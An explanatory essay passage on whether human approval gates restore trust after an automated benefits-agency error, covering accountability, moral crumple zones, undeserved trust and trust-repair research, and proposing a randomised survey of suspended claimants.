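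Johann Laux, who drew the distinction between gates and switches with Kevin Baum, has developed this idea for AI as "institutionalised distrust", a concept from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux would make the same assumption about the people who oversee AI. He would require organisations to justify their oversight with evidence that it works, change their auditors periodically, give people a way to appeal and open their decisions to scrutiny.

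These safeguards have drawbacks. An auditor who leaves after two years takes knowledge of the system with them, and Laux acknowledges that rotation can reduce competence. Staff may also feel insulted by constant checking. Managers could reduce that resentment by accepting checks on their own work, for example by publishing the caseload they set as well as the errors caseworkers missed.

### Who answers for an approved error

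The approval gate puts a caseworker's name in the log. A claimant whose payment was stopped now has someone to question, whereas before they might have been told only that "the system" had done it. An investigator also knows where to start, and the caseworker may read each case more carefully, since people tend to rely less on a machine when they expect to answer for a decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called one danger of such arrangements the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

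In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for failing to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. An attentive driver could have braked, but Uber had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

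A caseworker can be in this position without doing anything wrong. One who reviews 500 average files a month will see about 15 wrongful suspensions. With a 60% catch rate, the caseworker will approve six of them, or 72 a year, while working as well as the agency expects. If one of the 72 leads to an eviction and a newspaper prints the caseworker's name, the agency will appear to have held someone to account. Other caseworkers will probably conclude that the gate exists to protect their managers. Some will start rejecting every doubtful file, and others will look for another job.

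The organisation may not escape blame either. In Coombs's theory, people hold an organisation less responsible for a technical error than for a human one. Adding a reviewer makes the agency's next wrongful suspension look like human error. If the gate stops 60% of errors, the agency is worse off overall only if the blame for each remaining error rises to more than 2.5 times its original level. If the gate stops only 14%, an increase of about 16% is enough. Nobody can really add up blame like this, but the comparison shows why a weak gate is a risky way to repair a reputation.

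Approvals should still be logged by name, because otherwise the agency couldn't tell a careless reviewer from an overloaded one. Each party should answer for what it controls: the caseworker for reading the file and using the evidence in it, the manager who sets the caseload for the gate's overall catch rate, and the model's provider for faults in the model.

The approver's name also doesn't have to go to everyone. A regulator needs it in the log, along with the name of the manager who decided how many files a caseworker would review. A claimant mainly needs to reach someone who can change the decision, so a team's direct phone number may be more useful than the name of a caseworker who has moved to another office. Customers usually hold the company responsible and have little use for an employee's name.

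### Whether the trust is deserved

In-Mind's article warns that a person's presence can increase trust even when the person changes nothing. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor can't explain it or has no authority to change it.

Undeserved trust can leave people worse off than distrust would. Suppose 100 claimants would wrongly lose a payment, and 40 of them would appeal and get it back, leaving 60 without their money. The agency then adds a human approval gate, but caseworkers approve nearly everything and stop only ten of the errors. Claimants who hear that a person checked their case assume the decision is right, and only 30% of the remaining 90 appeal. Those 27 get their money back, but 63 people don't, three more than without the gate. The agency also receives fewer appeals, which managers could mistake for proof that the gate works.

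The agency could limit this risk by using the letter that mentions the caseworker to tell claimants that approved suspensions are sometimes wrong and to explain how to challenge one. This might reassure people less, but any trust they lose because of an honest description of the gate was not justified.

Regulators can be misled in a similar way. A regulator that treats a gate's existence as evidence of safety could give an organisation the kind of cover that the Ombudsman's report gave Robodebt. It should ask for the catch rate before it reassures the public. Staff are harder to mislead because they know how long they spend on each file.

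### Whether the trust lasts

Even sincere attempts to repair trust often restore only part of it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of the robot's communication, and their confidence in its competence only partly returned.

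Further failures make trust harder to restore. In a 2023 study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. A promise to do better is a weak response here because the next mistake breaks it.

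A robot's apology is a much smaller step than an agency's reform, but the pattern matches research on people. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied trust in a repeated game played for money. After a player behaved selfishly, consistently trustworthy actions could restore trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the player had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and consistently trustworthy actions.

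The wording of the agency's announcement therefore matters. "A caseworker will examine every suspension" becomes false if staff shortages force caseworkers to approve some files unread. "A caseworker will examine every seasonal worker's suspension, and we will publish how many errors they miss" is less impressive, but the agency can keep that promise. Some wrongful suspensions will still get through, but the agency will have warned people that this would happen.

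How quickly trust can return also depends on how often people deal with the organisation. Staff see the gate every day and can judge it within weeks. Customers who use a service regularly can watch it improve, if they haven't already left. A regulator can wait for several audits. A claimant may hear from the agency about a suspension once in five years, so most claimants will never see a run of good behaviour, and a prompt repayment may be the only sign of it they get.

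Organisations trying to recover from a scandal have usually needed more than new controls. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey's *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* examines a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The measures it considers include open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and reform of the whole system. An approval gate would belong to the last of these. A single case can't show which measures mattered most, or whether the company would have recovered with fewer.

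### How close the experiments come

None of these experiments tests whether adding an approval gate after an AI incident restores the trust of the people harmed by the incident, which is what the benefits agency wants to know.

| Study | Did people see a failure first? | What differed between groups or stages | How it differs from a gate added after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki | No | Whether humans stayed in the decision loop | It measures initial trust |
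| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) | No | Whether people could adjust forecasts | The people adjusting were the users |
| Srinivasan and Abi (recall) | Yes, in a news item | Human or technological supervision | No group went without new supervision |
| Nakayachi and Watabe | Yes, in a news report | Voluntary or imposed monitoring | The monitoring was of a company's conduct |
| Kim and colleagues | Some did, and saw it corrected | Errors by the adviser, and the role of AI | Software checked a person |
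| Naderi and colleagues | Yes, in person | Before and after an apology | The robot added no new check |

These experiments probably overstate how much a human approval gate would restore trust after a real incident. Someone who reads about a recall for five minutes has little reason to stay angry, while a claimant who had to borrow money for rent may be angry for years. If announcements about supervision have small or mixed effects on people with nothing at stake, they probably won't win over people who lost money. This is a guess, though, and people harmed by an unchecked decision may instead value a human check more than anyone else does.

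The agency is well placed to test whether human approval restores trust, because it has to write to all 2,400 seasonal workers whose payments it suspended. Every letter could explain the error, apologise and say how the agency will repay anyone it wronged. A third of the letters, chosen at random, could add that a caseworker will now approve each suspension, and another third could add both this and the gate's measured catch rate. The agency could then have an outside organisation survey all three groups about their trust in the agency after a month and again after a year.

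If a third of the recipients replied, each group would have about 270 people, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share who trusted the agency. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. The survey should also ask whether people would appeal against a suspension they thought was wrong, since an announcement that raised trust but discouraged appeals could do harm. The survey would test only the effect of the announcement. To test the gate itself, the agency would have to leave some claimants without it and expose them to errors it already knew about.
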